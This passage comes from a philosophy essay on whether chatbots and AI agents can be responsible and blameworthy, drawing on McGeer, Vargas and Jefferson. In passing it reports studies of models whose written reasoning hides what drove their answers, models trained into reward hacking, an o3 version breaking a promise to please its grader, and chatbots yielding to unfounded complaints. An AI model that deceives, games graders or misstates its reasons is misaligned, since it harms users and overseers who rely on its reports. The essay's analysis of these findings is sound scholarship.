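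If responsibility were like fashion, chatbots would become responsible as soon as enough people treated them as responsible, but if it were like redness, everybody could treat them that way and be wrong. On McGeer's view, it depends on whether treating a chatbot as answerable makes it more answerable, as often happens with children. A user's expectations may affect the rest of the conversation, but they usually don't change the model's weights. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a related point about delegating work in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't, but nothing guarantees that such a talk will change an AI agent's underlying dispositions.

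### Infants, silence and autism

The condition excludes a six-month-old baby, as nearly everyone would, because the baby doesn't make or answer claims. Older children gradually begin to take part in giving and asking for reasons. At first, parents supply both sides of the conversation, as when they tell a toddler who has taken Jill's toy that she is sad and that he has to give it back. According to Jefferson and Sifferd, young children feel answerable mainly to the people who look after them, and by the age of ten most know that other people judge them morally.

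The condition should not require speech. A woman who loses her speech in a stroke can still shove a nurse out of spite, and it still makes sense to ask her why, even if she can only respond by looking away. Whether she meets the condition depends on whether she can understand the complaint. That can be very hard for others to tell, and a family that mistakes silence for a lack of understanding may wrongly stop treating a relative as someone with reasons of her own.

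Watson himself raised a different worry, that some people seem to have left the moral community altogether. The philosopher Robert H. Wallace (not R. Jay Wallace) explains that, if only members of that community are responsible, people are excused by their own extreme evil. The theorist can avoid this by asking what someone is able to do rather than what he is willing to do. A torturer who laughs at his victims' complaints because he knows exactly what they mean is still able to answer them, but it is less clear whether JoJo is.

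Autistic people are a harder test for McGeer and Pettit. If moral agency depends on picking up other people's reactions, those who find them hard to read would seem to be worse moral agents. But Jefferson and Sifferd point out that autistic people, as a group, are no more likely than others to behave immorally or commit crimes. Studies have found that autistic children make much the same moral judgements as other children, and in one study they judged harming people more severely.

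Jefferson and Sifferd explain this by distinguishing two roles of an audience, informing people about what is wrong and motivating them to avoid it. An autistic student packing up his notes may not realise that a librarian who points at the clock and asks "Are you almost finished?" means that he must leave at once. He has missed information, which may excuse him on this occasion, but he doesn't lack concern for her. She can solve the problem by telling him plainly that she has to collect her children. The autistic actor Rick Glassman asks people to tell him outright if they find him weird, because he won't pick up on it. A German who misses an understated British rebuke has the same kind of excuse. Jefferson and Sifferd argue that exempting autistic people from responsibility altogether would be disrespectful, because it would treat them as less than full partners in moral discussion.

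Autistic people generally want to be able to justify themselves, but Jefferson and Sifferd cite anecdotal evidence that they care less about whether others approve of a particular decision. Most people might think a milestone birthday excuses a long flight, while an autistic person who believes such flights are wrong may refuse to make the exception. Caring less about approval can be an advantage when the people giving it approve of wrongdoing. For example, people who cheat on their taxes often have friends who do the same, and online groups can encourage far worse behavior.

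Holroyd suggested that people could answer to an imagined audience instead. Jefferson and Sifferd object that anyone who can work out what an ideal audience would say doesn't need an audience. They recommend applying one's own principles consistently and listening to the people one's actions affect. This seems right, and it improves the condition. A participant has to be able to say "No, I was right" when that is true. Many chatbots notice disapproval easily and tend to give way to it even when the complaint is unfounded.

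### What a chatbot is bound by

Suppose a chatbot tells a user on Monday that it will stop recommending hotels without step-free access. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation, and it recommends such a hotel. Unless the product saves notes between conversations, nothing from Monday affects Tuesday's answer.

Forgetting doesn't normally release anyone from a promise. If the landlord has no memory of promising to come on Monday, the tenant can show him the text he sent, and he will have to accept that he is bound by it. The user can likewise paste in Monday's conversation, and the chatbot will probably apologise, but it might well also apologise if she pasted in a promise she had made up. The landlord can also check his own phone and diary, and he can be held to the promise even if he refuses to look, whereas a chatbot without records has to rely on the user to tell it what it said.

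It also matters who has to honor a commitment. A chatbot's words can create one that belongs to the company using it. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline refused his claim, and he took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia. In 2024 the tribunal rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to compensate him.

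Baum and colleagues defend a similar arrangement for AI agents. They imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Suppose it tells a student that the professor will read her thesis by Friday, and the professor doesn't. On their account, the professor owes the student an answer, even without having done anything wrong. This is because the professor had the chance to set limits on the agent beforehand. This doesn't rule out the agent being answerable too. If a human secretary had made the promise, the student could have complained to both the secretary and the professor.

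### Many copies at once

Suppose a hotel's chatbot, which talks to many guests at once, promises the last room to Anna in one conversation and to Ben in another. A clerk who did this would have wronged one of them, and both would know whom to blame. With the chatbot, there are several candidates for blame.

If the participant is the single conversation, each promise may have been honest, but the participant that made it is gone once the guest closes the window. If it is the underlying model, it made two incompatible promises, yet nothing in either conversation could have revealed the conflict. The participant could also be the character the model presents, with its name and manner, though a company can keep the character and replace the model behind it. Or it could be the whole service, including the booking records and the staff who maintain them. Of these candidates, the service is most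 like a club or a business, which can be bound by what one of its officers says, and it is largely made up of people.

The choice matters to a forward-looking theorist because blame needs to affect whatever will act next time. The next guest's treatment depends on the model and the records, and Anna's complaint may not change either. The hotel could fix this by giving every conversation access to one list of promises. The copies would then be no harder to understand than a team of clerks sharing a reservations book, and a complaint entered in the book would affect them all.

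The professor's agent is easier to identify than the hotel's chatbot. It has one job and one employer, and if it keeps a log, it can look up what it promised. So the number of copies doesn't justify excluding every AI system, though it is a good reason to ask which part of a product a user is talking to.

### Whether the explanations are true

Answering for an action usually involves explaining it, and a chatbot's explanation may have little to do with what produced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. The researchers also trained models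 in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer with a hint attached. The models learned to do this in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Another Anthropic team examined the internal computations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined two calculations, one estimating the total and the other working out its last digit. When the team asked how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned to add separately from learning to explain addition.

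Later in 2025 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, found that models' reports about themselves aren't always guesswork. He planted the activation pattern for a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed anything. At best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it rarely reported one when he had planted nothing. He also inserted out-of-place words, such as "bread", into a model's answers. When asked about such a word, the model tended to call it an accident, but it was more likely to say the word was intentional if he had planted the matching pattern beforehand. This suggests that a model can sometimes check whether words attributed to it fit its earlier processing, although the check is easy to fool.

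These models are old, but experiments from 2026 also give mixed results. The written reasoning of the late version of o3 was revealing, since it openly described the model's broken promise as deception. But asking models to explain before judging the Reddit dilemmas changed many of their verdicts, so an explanation given after a verdict isn't reliable evidence of how the model would have reasoned to one.

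People are unreliable about their own reasons too. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position. They praised things like the knit instead. We still consider people who make such mistakes able to take part in giving reasons.

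But an explanation also bears on what the speaker does next. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its knit has given her friends a reason to expect her to reject a coarser pair next time. If she buys the coarser pair, they can ask what changed. Even if her explanation was false when she gave it, it can still guide what she does later. The better test for a chatbot is whether its explanations guide its later behavior, and the model that endorsed the shipping charter but usually chose profit failed that test.

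### Whether to count chatbots in

One argument for counting chatbots as participants is that they understand complaints well enough to dispute them, and can withdraw a claim or redo the work. A user who points out a mistake often gets the response she would want from a person, and gets it sooner. Chatbots forget promises, misdescribe their motives and give in to anyone who sounds angry, but people do too. If those failings don't exclude people, they can't exclude a chatbot just because it is a machine.

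However, most people fail in these ways only occasionally, and they face consequences from others when they do. A landlord who keeps breaking his word loses tenants, and someone who always caves in loses her friends' respect. An ordinary chatbot can say "I promise", but it has no way of finding out on Tuesday what it promised on Monday, and someone else bears the consequences if the promise is broken. Its explanations also give people little reason to expect anything of it later. Such a chatbot takes part in discussing reasons but is held to account rather little for what it did.

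The professor's agent could do better. When the student complains about her thesis, it could check its log, confirm the promise, clear the professor's Monday morning for reading, and stop promising dates without checking the calendar. If it could also correctly tell her when a promise she remembered wasn't in the log, she would have most of what she could ask of a human secretary. She could still complain to the professor, as she could with a human secretary.

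## Whether the added conditions make the good effects redundant

Requiring moral sensitivity, or the ability to answer a complaint, gives forward-looking theories more believable verdicts about dogs and spam filters. But it also makes them resemble desert theories, whose defenders excuse the dog too, because it couldn't understand what it was doing wrong. If both sides agree that a capacity determines who is a fit target of blame, it is hard to see what difference the good effects still make.

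### The redundancy argument

Written out, the worry is this:

1. The capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them settles who is a fit target of blame.
2. Desert theorists say that the same capacity settles it.
3. So a theory that never mentions the good effects of blame can pick out exactly the same targets.
4. So the good effects do no work in picking them out.

The premises describe much of the debate fairly well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, certain powers and capacities qualify someone as responsible in general. Brandenburg (2019), in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, finds that Fischer and Ravizza, Wallace, McKenna and Vargas all require sufficient reasons-responsiveness. These philosophers don't all justify blame in the same way. McKenna explains that, for a believer in basic desert, a person deserves blame just because of how she acted, and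 this needs no support from usefulness or any reasonable agreement.

But theorists can agree about who the targets of blame are and disagree about why. A bus company tests its drivers' eyesight for safety, even though it doesn't work out how many accidents each applicant would cause. If a new kind of windscreen let short-sighted people drive just as safely, the company could drop the test. A forward-looking theorist can say that the effects of blame likewise explain why the capacity matters. The effects can also affect whether people should keep blaming as they do. Jefferson says that people should give up their present ways of blaming, where possible, if these turn out not to foster moral agency. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers simply deserve blame could accept the same evidence and carry on as before.

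A blunter version of the worry is that theorists added the capacity condition only to exclude Campbell's dog. Anyone can save a theory from a counterexample by adding an exception for it. The bus company has a good answer to this charge, because even someone who has never had to turn an applicant away can see the connection between eyesight and safety.

### Deriving the condition from the purpose

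That suggests testing the condition by asking whether someone who knows what blame is for, but has never heard of Campbell's dog or the spam filter, would still arrive at it.

Someone who thinks blame is for producing better behaviour wouldn't require its targets to understand the accusation. She would look for targets that behave better after blame, and a dog can do that. She would probably prefer targets that understand the accusation, since they can learn from a late reproach and object to a mistaken one, but that preference wouldn't give her a reason to rule out the dog.

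If a defender of forward-looking blame thinks its purpose is to foster moral agency, she needs no special exception to exclude from blame a dog that steals its master's chops. The master can scold the dog every day for years without bringing it any closer to understanding why the chops are his.

However, this purpose supports a slightly different condition from the one most theorists adopt. If blame is meant to foster moral agency, its targets must be able to become or remain sensitive to moral reasons, but they need not have been able to respond to the reason they ignored. Similarly, someone who values piano lessons for the pianists they produce will look for pupils who can learn to play, whether or not they can play already.

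McGeer accepts this more modest condition. She holds that responsible agents need only be susceptible to the way attitudes like resentment build up moral capacities, and experience those attitudes as moral complaints addressed to them.

A theorist who requires existing capacity needs another premise. It could be about fairness, as it was for R. Jay Wallace, but fairness isn't an effect of blame. The theorist might instead say that people become discouraged, or stop listening, when others accuse them of ignoring something they couldn't have noticed. That is plausible for a boy whose teacher keeps calling him careless when he can't see the board. It may not be true of everyone, so it supports a rule of thumb better than a strict condition.

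### Why moral agency and not just good behaviour

The test would prove little if theorists had chosen the narrower purpose just to exclude the dog, so they need a reason to care about moral agency in particular.

Defenders of forward-looking blame could say that moral agency is the best route to good behaviour, since what Jane understands about kicking carries over to other situations. But if the goal is good behaviour, moral agency matters only where it helps to produce it. Scolding the dog in Campbell's example improves its behaviour without any moral agency, so on this defence we should scold it after all, unless a treat would work better.

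Forward-looking theorists could instead value moral agency for its own sake. Suppose a mother could choose between a son who is kind because he notices when people are hurt and a son who does all the same things from a perfectly reliable habit. Most parents would choose the first, even if they had no doubts about the habit. Jefferson similarly thinks that the aim should be to change how people think morally as well as what they do. Valuing agency in this way excludes the dog, but it requires a premise about value that no study of behaviour could establish. This requirement isn't unusually demanding, since desert theorists also rely on such a premise when they say that it is right for wrongdoers to get what they deserve.

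### Vargas's two levels

Vargas justifies the norms of blame by their effects, but identifies responsible agents by their capacities, using a separate account of moral sensitivity. Cabantangan (2024), in *Playing the Game of Praise and Blame*, illustrates this with the example of a friend who steals money from an unattended wallet. The owner blames her because she took it on purpose, and would have less reason to, or none, if she had taken it by accident. He is looking back at what she did and what it revealed about her attitude to him. Vargas argues that people should follow norms that look back in this way because doing so makes them more responsive to moral considerations over time.

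The effects aren't redundant here, since without them Vargas would have no justification for the norms. They also help determine how much capacity is enough. Holroyd explains that Vargas wants a standard that widens the range of situations in which people show moral sensitivity.

This creates the opposite problem, that the capacity may become redundant. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?*, the 2020 critique of Vargas, makes this complaint about the teacher and the rowdy boy.

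A driving test avoids this problem. The authorities set the pass mark with accidents in mind, but whether a learner passes depends on how she drives. Vargas could make capacity work in the same way if he had a threshold for how much capacity is enough. Without one, the teacher still has to consider the effects of blaming each group of pupils.

Some philosophers doubt that norms about past intentions are a good way to foster moral agency. McCormick (2013), in *Towards a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, calls revisionists' difficulty in justifying continued praise and blame the "normativity-anchoring problem". According to Cabantangan, McCormick points out that other practices might also foster moral agency, and Derk Pereboom thinks that people would do better to consider the effects each time they hold someone responsible. Vargas replies that a more effective system isn't worth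 adopting if it is too burdensome, for instance because human psychology makes it hard to internalise.

Cabantangan prefers to treat responsibility practices as a game in the philosopher Bernard Suits's sense, in which players accept rules that forbid the most efficient means. A golfer who wanted only to get the ball into the hole would carry it there. On this view, blame isn't objectionable just because something else would achieve its goals faster. But a golfer has agreed to play and can stop, whereas people seldom agree to be blamed, and blame often hurts them.

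In *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, Quigley gives up the claim that blame is justified by its effects. Cooperative societies probably couldn't have lasted without holding people accountable, which explains why humans resent wrongdoing. But perhaps only the practice's own standards determine when resentment is appropriate, just as no standard outside humour determines what is funny. For Quigley, the good effects explain why people blame but needn't justify it, which is close to the redundancy argument's conclusion.

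### The gap between the practice and the person

McGeer objects that Vargas's two accounts can conflict over the same person. Suppose the children of a village grow up kinder if everyone condemns every act of cruelty, because exceptions are hard to learn and easy to abuse. The villagers therefore condemn a man who has never been able to grasp a moral reason. On Vargas's account of responsible agency, this man is not responsible, but the good effects seem to justify blaming him anyway. McGeer calls this a justificatory gap.

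Vargas can narrow the gap by setting the standard of capacity so that the people who meet it are, as nearly as possible, the people on whom blame works. Where a gap remains, he can leave the decision to ethics more broadly, since a practice that fosters moral agency may still be unfair. This protects the man in the village only if the broader ethical theory contains a suitable principle of fairness. Vargas also turns the objection against McGeer. People often think it right to blame someone whom blame will never change, and her theory implies that they are mistaken.

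McGeer would close the gap by making susceptibility to blame's influence the mark of a responsible agent. She then has to explain what wrongdoers deserve. Philosophers usually take the angry remark "You could have done otherwise" to be about the moment of action. McGeer interprets it as encouragement to do better, which assumes that the person can. She therefore asks whether people who can improve deserve the feedback they need to do so, and thinks that withholding it fails to respect them as persons.

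This is a real sense of "deserve", as when a student deserves honest comments on her essay. But she deserves them whether the essay is good or bad, whereas a believer in desert thinks the wrong itself makes the reproach fitting.

### Jefferson's definition and its costs

Jefferson defines a responsible agent as someone who can develop or maintain moral agency through being held responsible, so the good effects are part of her definition. The redundancy argument fails against this definition because its first premise describes a capacity that anyone could specify without mentioning blame. Jefferson's condition is a capacity to benefit from blame and praise, which a desert theorist has no reason to require. The definition also easily passes the derivation test, and its drawbacks are in its implications about particular people.

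The dead can no longer benefit from anything. Jefferson accepts that, strictly speaking, they are not blameworthy now, although they may have been while they lived. She thinks condemning them still does good, because the living care about how they will be remembered. Outrage can also continue after its target dies, because people don't think about effects each time they blame, and blame may work better if they don't.

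A suicide bomber makes this more awkward, because he dies before anyone can blame him. Jefferson can say that the bomber was responsible when he pressed the button, and that he would have been a fit target for blame had he survived. Most people would say more simply that he is to blame. Jefferson could agree with them by adopting Bonicalzi's reading of Schlick, on which it is enough that punishment could in principle have influenced the person. This seems a small change worth making.

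Jefferson's exemption for psychopaths is harder to accept, because some people would say their ill will makes them deserve more blame. She replies that there is no point in appealing to someone who can't understand the appeal. She also thinks such exemptions will be very rare, and that in doubtful cases people should prefer to hold someone responsible.

But someone could make himself unreachable. Suppose a businessman surrounds himself with flatterers and learns to laugh at every complaint, until no reproach affects him. By Jefferson's definition, he has escaped responsibility. She could still say that he was responsible for hardening himself, much as people hold a drunk driver responsible for starting to drink. Vargas mentions this kind of responsibility for making oneself incorrigible.

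The case of the person too wise to improve is less troubling. Jefferson doubts that such a person exists, and also considers the possibility that this person fails only in extremely demanding situations. Blame would then be unwarranted because the situation was too demanding, which would excuse anyone. Jefferson's definition also covers *maintaining* moral agency, and someone with nothing left to learn may still need other people's reactions to keep her from becoming careless.

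The most serious problem involves blaming someone for other people's benefit. On Jefferson's definition, whether someone is responsible depends only on facts about that person, but she also counts the effects on everyone else when justifying the practice of blame. McGeer's gap can therefore reopen. If Smart's Tommy can't learn from a telling-off but the rest of the class can, the schoolmaster seems to have a reason to tell him off in front of them.

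Jefferson rejects both accepting this result and ignoring the benefits to bystanders. Instead, she makes responsible agency a necessary condition that no benefit can outweigh. She adds that blaming people who aren't responsible doesn't improve anyone's moral agency, because such blame rests on a misunderstanding of what can be expected of them.

That second claim is doubtful. If Tommy's classmates know he can't do the work, they will learn only that the schoolmaster is unfair, but if they think he is lazy, they may draw a good lesson about effort from a false example. Jefferson's strict condition is what protects Tommy, and it is strict because of a right not to be blamed, which she doesn't derive from the purpose of blame. Her theory keeps the good effects from being redundant, but like Vargas's, it also has to rely on fairness.

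### A system that has the capacity but doesn't learn

Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides hardship claims. It notices when claimants have misunderstood a form and gives their distress proper weight, whether or not anyone is checking. One day it carelessly rejects a widow's claim. She sends it an angry complaint, but nothing anyone writes to it will change how it deals with people.

If the capacity is enough, as the redundancy argument assumes, she can fittingly blame it, and on Vargas's account of agency it may well be responsible. That doesn't settle whether blaming it is justified. Blame usually works on human adults, so a norm that includes a stubborn man who never learns from it can still do good. If no agent of the insurer's kind ever learns, a norm that includes them would have to do good in some other way, perhaps by keeping people alert to how insurers treat claimants. This is the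 reverse of the village case, since the agent could be responsible without anyone having a forward-looking reason to blame it.

Jefferson uses "responsible" for agents whom blame can help. Blame can't help this agent, so on that definition it isn't responsible. It is exempt along with the psychopath, although it may understand the widow's position better than her neighbours do. That result sounds wrong if "responsible" is read as a compliment, but Jefferson doesn't use the word that way.

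### A system that learns but lacks the capacity

Suppose a homework program mocks pupils for their mistakes. It doesn't treat humiliation as a reason against anything, but it updates itself whenever a parent complains. If it learns only to avoid certain phrases, it is a more elaborate spam filter, and both Vargas and Jefferson would exclude it. If hundreds of complaints gradually teach it to recognise humiliation in situations no parent mentioned, and to avoid causing it, the two disagree. Jefferson's definition includes the program from the start, at least in part, because being held responsible develops its moral agency. For Vargas, the program becomes responsible only once it has that capacity. Until then, the parents' blame would resemble most blame of young children, which he considers a pretence that may do them good.

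Brandenburg thinks "pretence" is the wrong word. She describes a father on a train whose four-year-old son is shouting about everything he sees and shoving his father for attention. The father tells him sharply that other people are reading. The father's annoyance is real, and the boy whispers for the next fifteen minutes, though he couldn't yet have seen for himself why the noise mattered. Brandenburg calls the father's response reproach. Blame, as she uses the word, also implies that the target could already have responded to the reason without help.

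Reproach can also work without teaching anything lasting. Brandenburg's example is Earl, a man with severe brain damage who appears in a Louis Theroux documentary. Earl verbally abuses his mother, and when Theroux suggests that he apologise, he says that she doesn't care. Theroux looks pointedly at her. She is crying, and Earl apologises and hugs her. Brandenburg admits that Earl may only have wanted to please Theroux. On her more hopeful reading, the reproach let him respond to his mother's distress on that occasion, even if he will need the same help next time. A chatbot that takes account of a complaint only until the conversation ends might be in a similar position.

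Brandenburg's distinction gives a forward-looking theorist a good way to describe the homework program. The purpose of fostering moral agency supports reproaching the program as soon as it can learn to care about humiliation, or at least to act as if it did. McGeer might ask for more, since she requires the target to experience the complaint as a moral one and suspects that human emotions matter a great deal to that experience. But the claim that the program should have known better would be false until it could have known better, even if the program learned a lot from hearing it.

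## Thresholds and degrees

If a homework program slowly learns from complaints to recognise humiliation, no single complaint marks the point at which it could have known better. Vargas still needs the program to become responsible at some point. On the threshold view, a system either is a fit target of blame or it isn't, so there must be such a point, even if nobody can find it. On the graded view, a system can be a fit target to a degree, and the program becomes one gradually.

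### Equal standing above a minimum

On the threshold view, people above the line can differ in how sensible or kind they are, but these differences don't affect whether others may blame them. John Rawls described this kind of property in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using the example of points inside a circle. Some are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. He used the idea to explain how people with unequal moral abilities can have an equal claim to justice.

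Bruce Waller, who thinks nobody is ever morally responsible, finds the same idea behind ordinary blame. In a passage Gregg Caruso quotes in Lake's symposium on *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, Waller says the system starts by assuming that "all who reach the plateau level" of competence are responsible. He thinks this is unfair no matter how able the person is.

The plateau view, on which everyone above the threshold is equally open to blame, has practical advantages. A quick-witted person and a slow-witted one can each demand an apology from the other without anyone first testing their abilities. But the view has awkward results for people near the threshold. If a girl crosses it one afternoon when she is eight, her brother can fittingly blame her for what she does that evening but not for what she did that morning.

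According to *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, Kant held a stricter all-or-nothing view of actions: every human action is either wholly determined by nature or wholly free, which leaves no obvious room for partial responsibility. The paper considers three attempts to make room for it within his system and rejects them all.

Most defenders of a threshold don't go that far. Coates and Swenson report that Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold but let blameworthiness vary above it. Similarly, someone could say that all ordinary adults are fit targets of blame, but that some deserve more blame than others for a particular act.

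### Difficulty and understanding

People assume in everyday life that blameworthiness comes in degrees, as Nelkin (2016) notes in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*. Nelkin, like Coates and Swenson, connects how blameworthy someone is to how hard it was for them to do the right thing.

Coates and Swenson measure difficulty by how much would have to change before the same way of thinking led the person to act on a good reason. Marcia is too depressed to get off the couch and drive to the airport, and it might take a fire or a million dollars to get her up. Thomas stayed in to watch a favourite film, and would have gone out if the programme had been slightly duller. Thomas is more to blame because he was closer to doing the right thing.

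This measure doesn't distinguish Alexandra, who is 14, from Davis, who is 37. Each has robbed a convenience store but would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera. Coates and Swenson think that Alexandra is less responsible because she understands less. Teenagers tend to recognise a narrower range of moral reasons than adults and to apply them less consistently.

One consequence is that moral blindness reduces blame. Coates and Swenson accept that a racist in the American South before the Civil War was somewhat less responsible for his attitudes than a racist today, because he had less exposure to the reasons against them. They make an exception for someone who blinded himself, for instance by choosing to dwell on hateful thoughts for years.

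The nearness test works less well for a language model that picks its words partly at random. The late version of o3 sometimes kept its promise even when it believed that its grader rewarded breaking it. Each time it broke the promise, a different random draw might have led it to keep it. That change is even smaller than a duller film, so the test seems to make the model more responsible than Thomas, even though a different random draw isn't a response to a reason. It is better to measure how much such a system's conduct changes when the moral reasons change.

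### Why children are not the most responsible

Many people think that small children aren't yet responsible but that adults should still hold them responsible, because that is how children learn. Vargas can agree, but Jefferson can't, because she defines responsible agents as those suited to being held responsible. Instead, she says that adults hold partially responsible children partially responsible. If little Jane kicks Jimmy, Jefferson considers her less blameworthy than an adult who did the same, and would tell her off less severely and with more explanation.

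Jefferson says the degree of responsibility depends on the capacity to be moved by moral reasons. The obvious forward-looking measure would be influenceability, or how readily blame improves someone, but Jefferson rejects it because children would then be more responsible than adults. A telling-off may change what a three-year-old does for the rest of the week, while a man of fifty may have ignored the same complaint from his wife for decades.

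The six test cases show how far influenceability and moral capacity can differ. The scores below, out of ten, are invented for illustration. Influenceability is how much a reproach or correction improves later behaviour. For the sake of argument, a click on "not spam" counts as a reproach. Moral capacity is how wide a range of moral reasons the target can recognise and act on.

| Case | Influenceability | Moral capacity |
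|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 |
| Spam filter | 8 | 0 |
| Dog | 6 | 1 |
| Child of three | 7 | 2 |
| Adult | 4 | 8 |
| Chatbot | 9 within a conversation, 1 afterwards | 7 when giving advice, 3 when a coding test rewards cheating |

If responsibility were proportional to influenceability, the child would be nearly twice as responsible as the adult, and the spam filter exactly twice as responsible. If it were proportional to moral capacity, the child would be a quarter as responsible as the adult, the dog an eighth as responsible, and the filter not responsible at all.

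A forward-looking theorist might want to count both moral capacity and influenceability. Adding the two scores gives the filter 8 points out of 20, so the objection still applies. Multiplying them gives the filter 0, the dog 6, the child 14 and the adult 32, but it also lets the adult become less responsible by being stubborn. If he stops listening to anybody and his influenceability drops to 1, his product falls to 8, below the three-year-old child's. It makes more sense to let moral capacity set the degree of responsibility and to use influenceability only in deciding whether a reproach is worth making.

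This creates some tension with Jefferson's own definition, because children have the most moral agency left to develop. If the degree of responsibility depended on how much the practice helps someone, a three-year-old might still count as more responsible than her parents. To avoid this, Jefferson has to measure the degree by the capacity someone already has, as Vargas might, and use her definition only to determine who is responsible at all.

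### Less blame or another response

A lower score could mean less blame or a different kind of response. A judge who gives Alexandra a shorter sentence than Davis is giving her less of the same thing. A parent who takes a one-year-old's hand away after the child hits someone, and says "no", is responding in a different way, because the parent makes no accusation and wouldn't expect an apology even for a much harder blow.

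How often people correct someone is also distinct from how much that person is to blame. A father may tell off his three-year-old ten times in a morning and reproach his business partner once in a decade, but the partner can still be far more to blame for that one thing than the child is for all ten.

Jane is harder to classify than the baby. Jefferson's response to her is milder than blame of an adult, but it includes things an adult would rarely hear, such as the question of how she would feel if someone kicked her. Jefferson adds that adults often feign seriousness with children without feeling any resentment. She sees a continuous path from managing behaviour to full blame, as did Strawson, who wrote of parents that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances".

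In *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, Carty (2025) builds on this remark and on Strawson's idea that people can half-suspend their resentment. Carty is answering Shawn Wang, who doubts that feelings can track small differences in responsibility. In Wang's example, Heru and Henry each steal from Ann. Heru is very slightly less morally competent than Henry, and so slightly less responsible, but Ann's resentment is not fine-grained enough to reflect the difference. This is a problem for theories on which being responsible *consists* in being an appropriate object of resentment.

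Carty replies that emotions are more finely graded than Wang allows. Animals' fear responses, for example, vary closely with a threat's size, speed and distance, and parents gradually adjust their reactions as a child grows. The evidence about fear gives only limited support, because Heru's moral competence isn't as easy to see as a bear's size. Parents are a better example, since they have years to learn what a child can understand.

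Forward-looking theorists can accept that blame won't reflect every difference between wrongdoers, just as a school can give two pupils a B while knowing that they didn't do equally well. If Ann resents both thieves equally, both may still learn something from her resentment.

### Where the scale begins

Whether the spam filter has a small share of blameworthiness on the graded view depends on what the scale measures. If it measures responsiveness to reasons of any kind, the filter probably has a little, because it delivers a message when its user has moved many similar ones out of the spam folder. If only moral reasons count, the filter has none. But a thermostat with a sensor for fumes next door would respond to one morally important fact, so on a scale that starts at zero it might have a thousandth of an adult's responsibility.

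A defender could accept that result and say that a thousandth is close enough to nothing, but nobody could act on so small a degree. A neighbour can't ask the thermostat for a thousandth of an explanation, or resent it a thousandth as much as she would a landlord who ignored the fumes.

The alternative is to start the scale higher up, at a threshold. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, treats freedom similarly, with some actions not free at all and others free to different degrees. In the same way, a dog's owner can't hear a dog whistle even faintly, but the sounds he can hear range from a whisper to a shout.

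Any starting point above zero is a kind of threshold, but it doesn't have to produce a sudden jump in responsibility. Suppose blame requires a moral capacity of more than 1, and responsibility is proportional to the amount above 1. The dog then gets nothing, the child gets 1 and the adult gets 7, so the child is a seventh as responsible as the adult. A system that scores 1.1 gets only 0.1, so mistakenly placing it just below the threshold matters little. If everyone above the threshold instead kept their full score, a system at 1.1 would get 1.1 and one at 0.9 would get nothing, so a small error would matter much more.

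The starting point still needs a justification, or it will seem chosen just to exclude dogs. The purpose of fostering moral agency provides one, because a reproach can begin to serve that purpose once its target can see the point of a complaint, even dimly, and apply it to another case. A scale that starts there fits the homework program better than a plateau does, because the program can cross the threshold without anyone having to treat it differently the next day.

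### Three kinds of responsibility

A single scale may be the wrong model for responsibility. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), the philosopher David Shoemaker argues that there are three kinds of responsibility and that someone can have one without the others. Suppose a surgeon lets a patient wait in pain while he finishes his lunch. The patient might think him callous, which concerns his character. She might ask why he finished lunch instead of coming at once, which concerns his judgement. Or she might resent how little he cared about her. Shoemaker calls the corresponding kinds of responsibility attributability, answerability and accountability.

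Accountability is the kind of responsibility people usually have in mind when they talk about sanctions. *Owning Decisions* explains that it normally requires the agent to know what she is doing and to control it, because holding her accountable would otherwise be unfair. Jefferson says her own theory is about accountability, so she can exempt psychopaths and still call them cruel.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, claim only attributability for machines. They imagine a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit. It detects a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so it drives over him. If a human driver did this for the same reason, people would call him ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think the taxi is ruthless too, because its lack of any desire to avoid killing people explains what it did.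 The fitting response is to judge it badly and disapprove, without anger or punishment.

Altehenger and colleagues deny that their view makes dogs and toddlers blameworthy. On their account, a missing desire explains an action only if the agent could fairly easily have had it, and biology prevents a dog from acquiring a desire not to kill people. A programmer could have given the taxi that desire. This is an odd basis for blaming the taxi, since the fact that the desire was easy to add seems to count mainly against whoever failed to add it. They also say that it would not be a serious problem if dogs were blameworthy in this limited sense. That reply is stronger, because calling a dog vicious is much less strange than demanding that it justify what it did.

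A critic may say that this kind of blame is only what Smart called dispraise, applied to character. The comparison seems fair, and it explains why the claim about the taxi is easier to accept than it sounds, but it doesn't show that demanding an apology from the taxi could be fitting.

Daniel Tigard has applied Shoemaker's distinctions to machines more broadly. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he draws on recent theories of responsibility to show how people might hold AI systems responsible, though he admits that this departs from the fuller responsibility of humans. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), a reply to a critic, he says that AI systems aren't similar enough in kind to people to have the same sorts of responsibility, but that people's moral practices can adapt to them.

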